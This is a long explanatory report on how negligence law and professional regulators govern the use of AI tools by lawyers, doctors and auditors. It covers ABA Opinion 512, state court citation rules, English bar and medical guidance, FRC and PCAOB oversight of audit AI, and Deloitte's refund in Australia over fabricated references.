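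Subtler mistakes may eventually cause more claims. The Law Gazette suggests that a typical future case will involve an important assumption that nobody questioned, or a persuasive analysis that a solicitor accepted too easily. *Artificial intelligence and lawyers' negligence* (Flenley, 2026) asks whether courts should judge an AI agent's work against that of a competent human solicitor or apply a different test. The human standard is the natural starting point because the solicitor remains responsible for the advice. It would become too lenient for a task once AI tools did it much better than solicitors and competent firms routinely used them for it.

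A duty to consider AI could also develop sooner for lawyers than for doctors, because the harm from not using it can be easier to prove. A patient has to prove that AI would have prevented an injury, whereas a client whose solicitor spent 2,000 hours on documents that software could have sorted in a week can use the bill as evidence of the loss.

Auditors face a different incentive. Auditing standards let them test samples of a company's transactions, so an auditor who samples properly and misses a fraud has followed accepted practice, like the doctor who prescribes the usual drug. Suppose a company records a million transactions, 40 of which are fraudulent. A random sample of 100 has about a 0.4% chance of including at least one of them. Software that scans the whole ledger might flag all 40, along with 3,000 unusual but legitimate transactions. If the auditor then dismisses flags on fraudulent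 transactions, the claimant has a written record of the warnings. The software therefore improves the audit but makes the auditor easier to sue, at least until scanning the whole ledger becomes standard practice. The rule in *Caparo* still prevents most investors from bringing such a claim in England.

### Hospitals and firms

Employers are usually liable for their employees' negligence. This vicarious liability depends on a person having done something wrong. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, explains that an English hospital cannot be vicariously liable for an AI, because AI has no legal personality, but it can be liable for an employee who used the AI carelessly. The same applies to a law firm and its employed solicitors. In the United States, many hospital doctors are independent contractors, and a patient who wants to hold the hospital liable for one of them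 generally has to show that the hospital presented the doctor as its own and that the patient relied on this.

National Health Service trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, also owe patients a duty of care that they cannot delegate. Clyde & Co conclude that a trust using AI for diagnosis is therefore unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the tool was defective. It could try to recover the money from the developer under an indemnity in the purchase contract or a 1978 statute on sharing liability. A trust breaches this duty only if somebody failed to take care, so not every wrong answer from a well-tested system would make it liable.

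A hospital can also be negligent in its own right. American hospitals must check doctors' competence before letting them practise and review it periodically, typically every two years. A patient could argue that a hospital should vet an AI system similarly, by reviewing its error record and certification and checking it again after installation. Courts are less likely to require a hospital to supervise each AI recommendation as it happens, since they rarely require hospitals to supervise even human doctors that way.

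*Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital* (1996), a case about defective jaw implants, shows why judges may hesitate to require hospitals to do much testing. The New Mexico Court of Appeals refused to hold the hospital strictly liable for the design of an implant that the treating doctor had chosen. It left open whether the hospital should have investigated the implants' safety, but doubted the value of repeating a federal regulator's work with far less data. Many AI tools, however, never go through federal review. The hospital's check may then be the only independent one before the tool is used on patients, and a small hospital may lack the expertise to do it well.

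### Developers and their licences

Patients who cannot prove that a doctor or hospital was careless may try to sue the AI's developer. Product liability could help them because it can make a manufacturer pay for a defect without proof of negligence. American courts have been reluctant to apply it to medical software that only advises a doctor, because they tend to regard such software as a service. Clyde & Co think the United Kingdom's Consumer Protection Act 1987 might cover a scanner with AI built in, but probably not a chatbot that a doctor consults. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing the Act's definition of a product. The European Union has extended its product liability rules to software, although *Beyond Automation* (2026) cautions that the practical effect depends on how member states implement them.

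Federal law gives a few American developers another defence. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court blocked state-law claims challenging the safety of a device that the Food and Drug Administration had approved after its most demanding review. The court had allowed such claims in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), where the manufacturer had only shown that its device was substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Nearly all AI medical devices have reached the market by this easier route, so most of their developers can still be sued.

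A developer may be able to limit its responsibility through its software licence. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023), a Supreme Court of Alabama case, the estate of Joshua Sampson sued two doctors, a clinic and the company behind a heart-screening program. According to the opinion on FindLaw, clinic staff entered test results into HeartWise's software, which generated a report, and a physician then used medical judgment to decide on treatment. The licence gave the clinic final responsibility for interpreting scans and making diagnoses. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that the court therefore found that the developer owed no duty of care in negligence on those matters.

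The decision is worrying if other courts apply it broadly to AI. The patient never signed the licence, yet it helped determine whom his family could sue. A developer could put the same clause in every contract, including those with small clinics that have no power to negotiate and too little insurance to pay a large damages award. The economic case for making the developer cover the shortfall is strongest in these cases. The clause also becomes less convincing as the software does more of the work, since a clinic cannot meaningfully retain responsibility for a clinical decision that nobody there makes.

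The UK taskforce also considers autonomy important, and thinks developers are more likely to be liable the more a system can do without human input (Pinsent Masons, *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*). Legal IT Insider adds that a company building an application for a known purpose may owe duties to those it affects, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model will usually not be liable for uses it could not foresee. Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, would go further and hold AI developers strictly liable for now, though courts could later judge them by a professional malpractice standard where the work requires discretion and experts disagree about how to do it.

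### When the patient asks the chatbot

American developers may also invoke the learned intermediary doctrine from prescription drug litigation. A drug company that adequately warns the prescribing doctor has normally met its duty to warn, because the doctor knows the patient and can pass on what matters. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, think the doctrine may similarly protect the developer of an AI system that advises doctors through the health record. The doctrine would cover only claims about missing warnings, and malpractice law would still govern the doctor's own duties.

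The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a doctor can use a drug's warning label to weigh its risks for a particular patient, while a general warning that a language model may be wrong does not tell the doctor which answer to distrust. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026) argues that a busy clinician is less able than the developer to notice when a model has produced a fluent but invented chain of evidence.

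The doctrine has no basis when a chatbot advises a patient directly, because no doctor is involved. Etkin and Joralemon expect developers to face a growing risk of liability in these cases. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court held in May 2025 that a chatbot can count as a product for claims of defective design. The parties settled in January 2026, before an appeals court could review the ruling.

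Etkin and Joralemon's most original suggestion is that courts may come to see doctors as negligent for not asking whether patients have stopped a drug, or are thinking of starting one, on a chatbot's advice, even if the doctors had nothing to do with the chatbot. In a 2024 survey of 2,406 American adults, 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those had changed their medication because of it. Hospitals' accreditation rules already call for clinicians to ask what patients are taking, but they do not clearly cover these changes. Etkin and Joralemon recommend adding one brief question about them to the intake form.

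Asking patients whether they have used AI is sensible, but the law probably won't require doctors to do it for some time. In an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 physicians, 29% had never had a patient disclose using AI, which suggests that many doctors do not ask. Where ordinary practice sets the standard, a doctor who did not ask could use that as a defence. A patient would have a better chance in a court willing to follow the reasoning in *Helling*, because one question costs far less than an eye-pressure test and the danger it might reveal is much more common than glaucoma in the young.

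## What bar and medical authorities require of lawyers and doctors who use AI

Where courts judge professionals by ordinary practice, a profession can influence the legal standard by telling its members what it expects of them. Legal and medical authorities have issued such guidance on generative AI since about 2023. Most have applied existing duties to the new tools instead of creating new duties, but in 2026 some American courts adopted binding rules.

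### Opinion 512, duty by duty

The main national statement on AI for American lawyers is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association's ethics committee issued on 29 July 2024. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Muchman, 2024), an account by a committee member, describes lawyers grappling with what the surge of new tools meant for their ethical responsibilities. The opinion is the committee's reading of the association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. The association does not license lawyers, and its rules bind them only in the version their own state has adopted.

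The duty of competence requires lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what a particular tool can do and where it fails, but not to become AI experts. They can use its output as a starting point but cannot rely on the tool alone for work that needs a lawyer's judgment, such as advising a client or negotiating a claim. The committee did not require anyone to use AI, though it thought some tools might become so common that competent practice would include using them.

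The committee was strictest about confidentiality. Some tools learn from what users type, so one client's secrets could appear in an answer to someone else, including a colleague in the same firm working for another client. A lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering information about the case into such a tool, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. The lawyer has to explain why the tool would help, what information would go into it and how others might use that information against the client. Even with other tools, the lawyer should read the terms of use and privacy policy, or ask someone who understands them.

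The duty to communicate with clients is looser. Lawyers must disclose their use of AI if the client asks or the engagement terms require it. They must also disclose it without being asked when the output will influence a significant decision, for example when a client is deciding whether to settle and the lawyer has used AI to predict the verdict. In other cases, whether they must disclose it depends on the circumstances.

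The duty of candour to the court requires lawyers to check citations and legal analysis before filing them, and to correct any material false statement they have made. Partners and managers must set a policy on AI, train their staff and supervise outside suppliers.

A lawyer who bills by the hour and spends 15 minutes entering facts into an AI drafting tool can charge for those 15 minutes and for the time spent reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the draft would once have taken. Lawyers generally cannot charge a client for learning a tool that they will use routinely. These rules are fair to clients, but they give lawyers who bill by the hour little reason to adopt AI, since they usually have to learn it on unbilled time and then bill fewer hours.

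### How much checking is enough

Under Opinion 512, how much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. A tool built for legal work that the lawyer has already used successfully may need less checking than a general chatbot, and a list of ideas needs less than a list of cases. In one of the opinion's examples, a lawyer uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts. If the lawyer has tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate, the lawyer does not necessarily have to read every contract.

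A small test can be falsely reassuring, however. Suppose a lawyer has 600 leases to summarise, checks 30 of the summaries and finds no mistakes. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is consistent with an error rate of about 9%, so more than 50 of the other 570 summaries could be wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for a first look at a property portfolio, but not if a single missed termination clause could ruin the purchase. The committee left it to the lawyer to decide how much risk is acceptable.

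The Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers in England and Wales, asks them in its *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technologies* (2026) to rate the risk of the application, the way they use the tool and the technology itself. Meeting reminders are likely to be low-risk and legal research medium-risk, while court submissions and work for vulnerable clients are high-risk. A barrister may get three different ratings for one task and has to judge how they interact.

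California considered a much stricter rule. LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) describes the first draft, which the state bar's ethics committee approved in March. The committee revised it in June after public comments. The State Bar of California's revised *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would require lawyers to exercise professional judgment over what they put into a tool and what comes out. They would have to verify legal authorities in particular, whether they cite them to a court, a client or anyone else. The revision is an improvement, because a lawyer who used AI to sort 100,000 documents would have to read them all to check every output.

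### Binding rules in the American states

Colorado was the first American jurisdiction to adopt AI-specific amendments to its lawyer ethics rules, according to Colorado Lawyer's *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026). Under the Colorado Supreme Court's *Rule Change 2026(02)* (2026), effective 8 January, lawyers who use technology "may be subject to discipline" for violations that result. The change lists ten rules that can apply to AI use, on subjects from fees to bias, but does not create a specific duty to check AI output. The drafters wanted to remind lawyers that the rules apply to any technology, and to avoid amending them for each new tool.

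The Rhode Island Supreme Court's order *In re Amendments to Article V, Rule 1.1* (17 June 2026) separates rules from advice more clearly. The court amended its comment on competence to mention the benefits and risks of "existing and developing technology". It also issued interim guidelines on generative AI that lack the force of law. Under the guidelines, lawyers must tell clients when they enter client information into any generative AI system, whereas Opinion 512 requires consent only for tools that learn from that information. They must also check opponents' filings for AI errors, and even one incorrect citation can be serious enough to report. A law firm that puts a chatbot on its website owes visitors seeking a lawyer the same duties as if they had come to the office, and the chatbot might accidentally create a lawyer-client relationship.

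In its guidelines, the court describes the prohibitions on false statements as covering unintentional ones. This is hard to reconcile with the rule on statements to courts, which, as the guidelines summarise it, forbids only knowing falsehoods.

The ethics amendments in Colorado and Rhode Island, and those proposed in California, are all in comments or introductory text. Under the Model Rules, comments guide interpretation but only the text of a rule is authoritative. California's rules explicitly prohibit discipline based on a comment alone. To discipline a lawyer for failing to check an AI's citations, the state's bar would therefore have to charge the lawyer with breaking an underlying rule, such as the duty of candour. California's amendments are not yet in force, and the State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page lists a further round of consultation that runs until 12 January 2027.

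Court filing rules have more direct force. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended its rule on signing court documents in *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026). Since 15 June, every signer, including people without a lawyer, has had to represent that the legal authorities in the document "exist and are accurately cited". A judge who finds otherwise can impose sanctions ranging from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

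The Florida rule is stricter than it looks in two ways. Signers already promise that a document has good grounds, but only to the best of their knowledge, information and belief, while the new promise about citations has no such limit. A careful lawyer who relied on a faulty database could therefore break the rule, although the judge could decide not to impose a sanction. The new clause also does not mention AI, so nobody has to prove that AI invented a cited case.

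At the same time, the Florida court barred local courts from making filers disclose their use of AI, which several had begun to do. New York's court system made a similar choice in *Effective June 1, 2026, The New York State Unified Court System* (2026). Lawyers must review AI-assisted papers and independently ensure that they contain no fabricated cases, but they do not have to disclose that they used AI. Unlike in Florida, individual judges can still add their own requirements. Requiring verification is better than requiring disclosure, because a disclosure does not assure the judge that the citations are correct, and it becomes less informative as more lawyers use AI.

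Florida's approach may spread. Barnes & Thornburg's *Federal Judge Proposes Rule 11 Amendment to Address Generative AI* reports that on 29 May, the day after the Florida court acted, Judge Barksdale proposed the same certification for federal civil cases. Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework* reports that a New York City Bar committee called in August for a national framework within the Model Rules.

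Bar authorities are starting to address AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited supervision. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on 31 October, include a separate guideline on systems authorised to act. A proposed Florida Bar opinion would set firmer limits. Under the proposal, according to *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026), agents should never take depositions or negotiate claims, and lawyers should tell clients when they are communicating with an AI program. The bar's ethics review committee was due to vote in the second week of December, with a final vote likely in the spring of 2027. Even if approved, the opinion would be advisory.

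### Solicitors and barristers in England and Wales

The Solicitors Regulation Authority sets standards but generally leaves firms to decide how to meet them. It received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Gazette, and then issued a warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026). Solicitors must make sure that the cases they cite are genuine and relevant and support the argument. Supervisors who do not review a junior colleague's work may also breach their duties if false citations reach a court as a result. The regulator will consider the notice when deciding how to act, and solicitors who do not take proper account of it risk discipline, although it is not a new rule.

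The regulator says solicitors should find out who can see the information they put into an AI tool, how long the provider keeps it and whether the provider will use it to train a model, and should not assume that a paid tool is safe. This guidance is more useful than a tribunal's remark, which the notice also cites, that putting client letters into a tool such as ChatGPT places them "on the internet in the public domain". The remark is not literally true, since other users cannot simply look the letters up.

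Barristers have had formal guidance since 18 May 2026. The Bar Standards Board treats any use of AI as outsourcing, so barristers remain responsible for the result, as they would for a contractor's work. They must disclose AI use when a client or court asks, or when it materially affects the service. Even barristers who never use AI should know enough to spot errors in an opponent's AI-generated submissions. *Treat Agentic AI With 'Absolute Caution,' BSB Guidance Warns* (Taddia, 2026) reports that the board advises "absolute caution" with AI agents.

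The Bar Council represents barristers but does not regulate them. Its note *Considerations when using ChatGPT and generative artificial intelligence* (2025) is not "guidance" for the purposes of the regulator's handbook, but the council presents the note's principles as "current professional expectations". Hogan Lovells expects the note to be relevant when anyone assesses how a barrister used AI.

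### Medical boards and associations

In April 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, the medical counterpart to Opinion 512. The federation represents American medical boards but cannot discipline anyone itself. It holds that a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to the AI's recommendations.

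Doctors who follow an AI's recommendation should be able to give a clinical reason for doing so, and those who reject one should record why. Following a recommendation without a clinical reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient recovers, though a licensing board rather than a malpractice court would handle such a case.

Some of the binding rules that followed came from legislatures. Since September 2025, Texas has required doctors to review records that AI creates and to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis. California requires clinics to label messages written by generative AI about a patient's health, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed them.

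The American Medical Association, the largest doctors' organisation, also favours disclosure when AI directly affects patient care. In June 2025 it adopted a policy calling for clinical AI tools to come with explanations and with data on safety and effectiveness. It wants an independent body, not the developer, to judge whether a tool is explainable. These policies guide the association's lobbying but do not bind doctors.

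The UK's General Medical Council applies its general standards, *Good medical practice*, to AI. Doctors remain responsible for the decisions they make with it and must work within their competence. They must also report incidents in which a medical device endangers a patient. This duty extends to many diagnostic AI tools, which are legally medical devices. A report can lead the device regulator to investigate the product, which the council has no power to do.

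| | Lawyers | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Check every authority before filing; other checks vary with the tool and task | Apply clinical judgment to each recommendation and have a reason for the decision |
| Disclosure | Usually on request or when AI affects an important decision; Rhode Island's guidelines go further | Medical bodies favour it when AI affects care; Texas requires it for diagnosis |
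| Responsibility for error | The lawyer and any supervisor | The doctor, though the American Medical Association wants developers to answer for autonomous systems |
| Force | Court filing rules bind; ethics opinions advise | General licensing duties and some statutes bind; AI guidance mostly advises |

The duty to verify AI output is clearer in law than in medicine because a lawyer can look up a case to see whether it exists. A doctor often has no equivalent source to check, so medical authorities ask for a defensible reason instead. That is much harder for a regulator to test, since a doctor who accepted an AI's answer too quickly can usually find a reason for it afterwards.

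### How advice becomes evidence

Non-binding guidance can still help a client win a negligence claim. Suppose a solicitor files an argument based on an invented case and the client loses. The client's expert could use the regulator's warning notice to show that competent solicitors check their citations. Under *Bolam*, the solicitor would then need evidence that a responsible body of solicitors files citations without checking them, and would struggle to find an expert willing to say so. The client would still have to prove that the mistake caused the loss.

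American lawyers face a similar risk. Under the Model Rules, breaking a conduct rule does not by itself entitle a client to damages, but it may be evidence that the lawyer breached the standard of care. An ethics opinion can help an expert explain what the rule requires. Rhode Island says its guidelines lack the force of law, but that would not necessarily stop an expert from relying on them in the same way.

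Guidance can also protect professionals. A lawyer who tested a contract-summarising tool as Opinion 512 describes has a respectable authority to cite if the tool later makes a mistake. Hall argues that departing from a clinical guideline proves little, since several approaches may be competent. The same reasoning applies to the details of checking, such as how large a sample to test. It gives little help to someone who did not check at all, since no professional body treats that as competent.

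The effect also depends on how a state defines the standard of care. In a state that defines it by what doctors customarily do, a doctor who recorded no reason for rejecting an AI recommendation could show that most colleagues do not record one either. The federation's guidance would then be evidence of what medical boards want, but not of actual practice.

Professional guidance on AI is poor evidence of how lawyers and doctors behave, because a lawyer who skips a required careful review leaves no record of skipping it. An opponent or judge can discover an invented case by looking it up, but an unchecked contract summary may sit in a file for years. Provisions that create records are more useful, such as the Bar Standards Board's suggestion that barristers keep audit logs and appropriate prompt histories.

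### Why the user is responsible

Nearly all these authorities place responsibility on the person using the AI. The Solicitors Regulation Authority reasons that AI has no legal personality, so solicitors remain accountable for their work however they prepare it. The Bar Standards Board relies on its existing outsourcing rule, and Colorado's drafters rely on the principle that professional duties do not change with the technology. There is also a practical reason, which is that licensing bodies can discipline only the people and firms they regulate, and these usually do not include AI developers.

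Holding professionals responsible for AI errors works well when they can detect the error. Checking that a cited case exists takes minutes, and the lawyer is better placed to do it than the developer. It works less well for faults inside the model. The Bar Standards Board expects barristers to understand how a generative AI tool was created and trained, including the scope of its data, but developers of general-purpose models publish only part of this information. A barrister can choose another tool, test it or negotiate better contract terms, but cannot inspect or alter the model.

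The American Medical Association is the main dissenter. It argues that developers of autonomous clinical systems are best placed to manage liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and must accept it. The association has an obvious interest in moving costs away from its members, but its argument is consistent with the economic case for making the party that can reduce a risk pay for it. The association also wants anyone who requires doctors to use an AI system to bear the liability if that requirement prevents the doctors from reducing the risk. This would matter most in hospitals that build AI into the health record, where a doctor may be unable to turn the AI off or choose another tool.

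## How audit regulators oversee AI in accounting

Audit regulators look for mistakes themselves, while bar regulators and medical boards usually learn of them from a complaint or a judge's report. Audit inspectors pick finished audits, read the working papers and question the people who did the work, even when the company is healthy and nobody has sued. Investors need this protection because courts rarely let them recover money from a careless auditor.

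In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees audits of listed companies. Congress created it in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. It writes the standards for these audits, inspects the firms that carry them out, and can fine firms or bar them from such work. It inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, appoints the PCAOB's board members and approves its standards and budget. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) has similar powers over British audits of listed companies, banks and insurers.

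Audit therefore already combines professional standards with statutory enforcement, and neither regulator has to prove that an investor lost money. In 2022, for instance, a tribunal fined KPMG £14.4 million because staff had misled FRC inspectors about two audits, partly by inventing meeting minutes.

### The FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI

In March 2026 the FRC published its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), which the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes as the first on the subject from any audit regulator. The FRC was not responding to failures that inspectors had found. The guidance is written for the central teams that build AI tools for auditors, and it groups the risks under deficient output, misuse of output and non-compliant methodology. Jones points out in *The risks and rewards of AI* that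 the firm and the partner who signs the audit report remain fully responsible for the work.

Output is deficient when the tool gets something wrong, for example when a language model invents, omits or distorts information, reasons badly or contradicts itself. Agents add other problems because they work in many steps. An agent that keeps compressing its instructions to save space can drift from its original goal, and a small error in one step can grow in the next. If each of ten steps is right 98% of the time and nothing catches the errors, all ten will be right only about 82% of the time.

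An auditor can also misuse a correct output. In one of the FRC's examples, a tool finds and summarises any leases in a set of contracts. The auditor mistakes this for a summary of the full contracts and misses other obligations that may belong in the accounts.

A firm's methodology may fall short of auditing standards even when the tool works and the auditor uses it as intended. Software can examine every transaction instead of a sample, but an auditor who checks the paperwork may learn more about each one. A firm that overrates the software's evidence could gather too little evidence on every audit where it uses the tool.

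The FRC describes four ways to reduce the risk of deficient output:

- **Design.** Developers can split a complex task into simpler ones, make the model cite its sources, and have a second model review the first one's work.
- **Certification.** The firm tests the tool for a particular use before auditors rely on it. Model vendors may not disclose their training data, so testing the output matters more than it does for other software. The firm may need to test again when the vendor updates the model.
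- **Training and internal rules.** Staff learn when to use the tool and how it tends to fail. The firm can also require them to use prompts that specialists have written and tested.
- **Human review.** Someone competent checks the output, sometimes by forming an independent view first, and watches for automation bias.

Testing, limits on how staff use a tool, and human review can partly replace one another. If a tool performs well in tests and staff can use it in only one way, a lighter review may be enough. If auditors write their own prompts, central testing is a weaker guide to how the tool will perform, and reviewers may have to do more. Adjusting the safeguards in this way is more realistic than relying on a final reviewer to catch every error.

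The FRC allows a firm to accept a higher risk of error from an AI tool if the audit as a whole would still be less likely to miss a material misstatement than it would with other procedures. This is the right comparison, but it is hard to make because the firm also has to know how often its traditional procedures fail. The FRC leaves nearly all these choices to professional judgement, which suits a fast-changing technology but makes it harder for an inspector to say that a firm has fallen short.

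### Choosing which contracts to test

One of the FRC's examples shows how the measures work together. An auditor checking a company's revenue usually tests a sample of its contracts. In the example, a hypothetical audit firm builds an AI tool to select the contracts most likely to cause errors in the accounts.

The tool first divides the contracts into numbered passages. A language model then extracts terms that suggest risk. Some, such as refund clauses, are easy to recognise. Others need interpretation, such as those that determine whether the customer gains control of the goods gradually or all at once, and the model evaluates these in a separate step. A calculator turns the results into a risk score for each contract, and the auditor tests every contract above a set threshold.

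| What could go wrong | Main controls |
|---|---|
| The prompt asks for the wrong terms | Accounting specialists help to write it, and the firm tests it on contracts from different sectors |
| The model misses a relevant term | The firm tests extraction separately and includes contracts that use unusual wording |
| The model misjudges what a term means | It can consult selected technical material, must cite the relevant passages, and refers uncertain cases to a person |
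| The score gives too little weight to a serious risk, or the threshold is too high | Specialists set the weights and threshold, and the firm tries them on real and invented combinations of risks |

The auditor checks only that the tool's overall result fits what the audit team knows about the company, and nobody reviews the classification of each contract, so the firm depends heavily on its earlier tests. While testing the selected contracts, the auditor must also watch for signs that the tool has misclassified the others.

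That last control is weak. Suppose a company has 2,000 contracts, 100 of them high-risk, and the tool flags 90 of those along with 95 ordinary ones. The auditor tests the 185 flagged contracts and so examines far more high-risk ones than the nine or so that a random sample of the same size would include. But the ten that the tool missed are among the 1,815 contracts the auditor does not test. If those ten share an unusual wording, the tool may miss the same wording at other companies too.

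A random check of 60 unflagged contracts would have less than a one-in-three chance of finding any of the ten missed contracts. But if the firm ran the same check on 50 similar audits and pooled the results, it could expect to find 16 or 17 missed contracts, enough to notice a pattern. The FRC suggests that firms monitor how their tools perform, and checks like this would give them data for doing so.

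In the FRC's other example, a tool summarises the minutes of board meetings, but the auditor must still read them. The hypothetical firm considered dropping this requirement but kept it because it judged that current models might not be consistent enough. The tool may help the auditor notice more, but it will not save much reading.

### How the six largest firms certify their tools

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC certify audit technology. In 2024 the FRC asked the firms about their procedures, read their policies and looked at a small sample of tools. It did not measure how accurate the tools were.

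All six firms had a process for certifying tools before general use, though some had not set it out in a formal policy. Every process included tests of whether the tool worked as intended. Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations on the certification form; others said they covered them in training or guidance. Some older tools had never been formally certified. One firm required every tool to be recertified at least every three years.

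None of the firms formally measured whether the tools improved audit quality. They mostly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage software licences. One firm reported usage against targets, which could reward auditors for using a tool whether or not it helped. Without measuring quality, a firm cannot easily compare the tools with traditional procedures in the way the 2026 guidance describes.

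The firms acknowledged that their existing processes might not deal with the particular risks of AI, and were planning changes. At the time, they used generative AI only to assist staff, for example through chatbots, and not to gather audit evidence. The findings date from 2024, so the firms may have made some of these changes since.

Alongside the review, the FRC (2025) issued its first guidance on AI in audit, which focused on records and created no new requirements. *AI in audit* (FRC, 2025) separates what belongs in each audit's file from what the firm can keep centrally. In the contract example, the audit file shows which contracts the tool selected and why, while the firm keeps the tool's other documentation centrally. An inspector may therefore need both sets of records to judge one audit.

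The FRC has less influence over the companies that supply the technology. According to Jones, the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales says firms need to know where a developer's responsibilities end and their own begin, and that independent assurance of outside products may be hard to get. The FRC has announced a sandbox where firms can try AI tools with its input. This could expose faults early, but it does not give the FRC authority over developers.

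### The American rules

The PCAOB has no auditing standard specifically for AI, but it has amended its standards on audit evidence and on responding to risk to cover technology-assisted analysis. CPA Practice Advisor's *SEC Green-Lights New PCAOB Quality Control Standard* reports that the SEC approved the changes on 20 August 2024. The changes now apply to audits of the 2026 calendar year, according to a guide from CalCPA, California's professional society for accountants.

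The PCAOB requires auditors to evaluate whether the electronic information they use is relevant and reliable. When they use software to pick out items during detailed testing, they must also investigate whether those items point to misstatements or weak controls. The PCAOB did not write this rule for AI tools. It is still useful for them, but it does not cover how a firm should test or govern an AI model. Firms generally assume that existing standards allow them to use AI, but CalCPA notes that the PCAOB has not formally confirmed this.

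A broader standard, QC 1000, covers how firms manage the quality of all their audits. It was due to take effect in December 2025, but the PCAOB (2025) postponed it for a year. The PCAOB (2026) then eased several requirements in September, partly to reduce costs. The SEC approved those amendments on 2 November, according to the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*. The standard takes effect on 15 December 2026.

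Under one of the September amendments, a firm that finds a deficiency in one audit now has to consider whether others have the same problem only if the deficiency led, or could lead, to insufficient evidence or a wrong conclusion. This spares firms from chasing trivial errors. But a minor error by an AI tool can be the first sign of a fault that affects every audit using it, so a careful firm should look further than the amended rule requires.

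The PCAOB asked the public about its priorities twice in 2026. The first request, in March, also invited suggestions on how the board could use AI in its own work, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB requests public comment on strategic priorities in first open meeting*. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reports that dozens of the replies named AI and the growing private equity stake in accounting firms as top priorities. The second request, in June, concerned auditing standards.

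So far these consultations have not produced a project to write an AI standard. The PCAOB is researching data and technology, and its staff plan guidance on how companies and their auditors use "super intelligence", a term it does not define but which probably means AI in general. Audits of private companies follow separate standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The institute's standards board is considering guidance on generative and agentic AI, according to Accounting Today's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board plans future projects*.

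The PCAOB also has less money and fewer staff. Its 2026 budget was $362.1 million, 9.4% less than in 2025, and its *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget* forecast that headcount would fall from 864 to 817 over the year. The PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget* argued for deeper cuts to inspection staff. The board has approved $350 million for 2027, about 12% less than in 2025, but the SEC must still clear it (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

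Better methods could make up for some of the cuts. The board wants its inspections to focus more on firms' quality-control systems, which makes sense for AI because one firm may use the same tool on hundreds of audits. Its enforcement plans are more worrying. According to Umesh, the board will aim its inquiries at misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. The PCAOB's *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan* describes the target more broadly, as significant violations that pose risks to investors. This difference matters because a regulator that waits for damage gives up one of its main advantages over a lawsuit.

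### International standards

Many other countries base their rules on standards from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, and Britain uses adapted versions. The board's quality-management standard, ISQM 1, requires firms to obtain, maintain and use technology appropriately. Its standard on managing an individual audit, ISA 220, makes the lead partner responsible for quality and lists automation bias among the tendencies that can impair an auditor's scepticism.

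The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants revised its code in 2023 to deal with technology. Before using a technology's output, accountants must decide whether it is appropriate for the purpose. The changes took effect in December 2024 and cover consulting and tax work as well as audits. The code also restricts what technology a firm may sell or license to a company it audits, because an auditor should not check figures that its own software produced. This restriction will matter more as the large firms sell AI systems to clients.

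### Deloitte's refund in Australia

The best-known AI mistake by an accounting firm was in a consulting report rather than an audit. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system behind automatic penalties for jobseekers, and published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a law professor he knew of with a book the professor had never written. The report also contained other false references and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

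In October, the department published a corrected version supplied by Deloitte. It disclosed that the firm had used a generative AI model from OpenAI, and it listed 127 references, down from 141. Deloitte did not publicly blame AI for the errors. The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. Deloitte repaid the final instalment of its fee.

Audit inspectors had no role because this was consulting work. The department could deal with the problem under its contract, without having to prove that anyone had relied on the false references and lost money. But the remedy depended on luck, since Rudge could spot the errors only because the department had published the report and he knew the field. Audit working papers are confidential, so if an AI tool invented support for an auditor's conclusion, no outside academic could read it.

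### What inspectors can see that courts cannot

No audit regulator appears to have publicly fined a firm over an AI tool's mistakes in an audit. But according to CalCPA, recent PCAOB inspection reports list deficiencies in how firms use AI to find unusual accounting entries. Some firms had not recorded how they calibrated the tool, what data it used or how they dealt with false alarms. CalCPA does not name the firms or say how many there were, so its account does not show how common the problem is.

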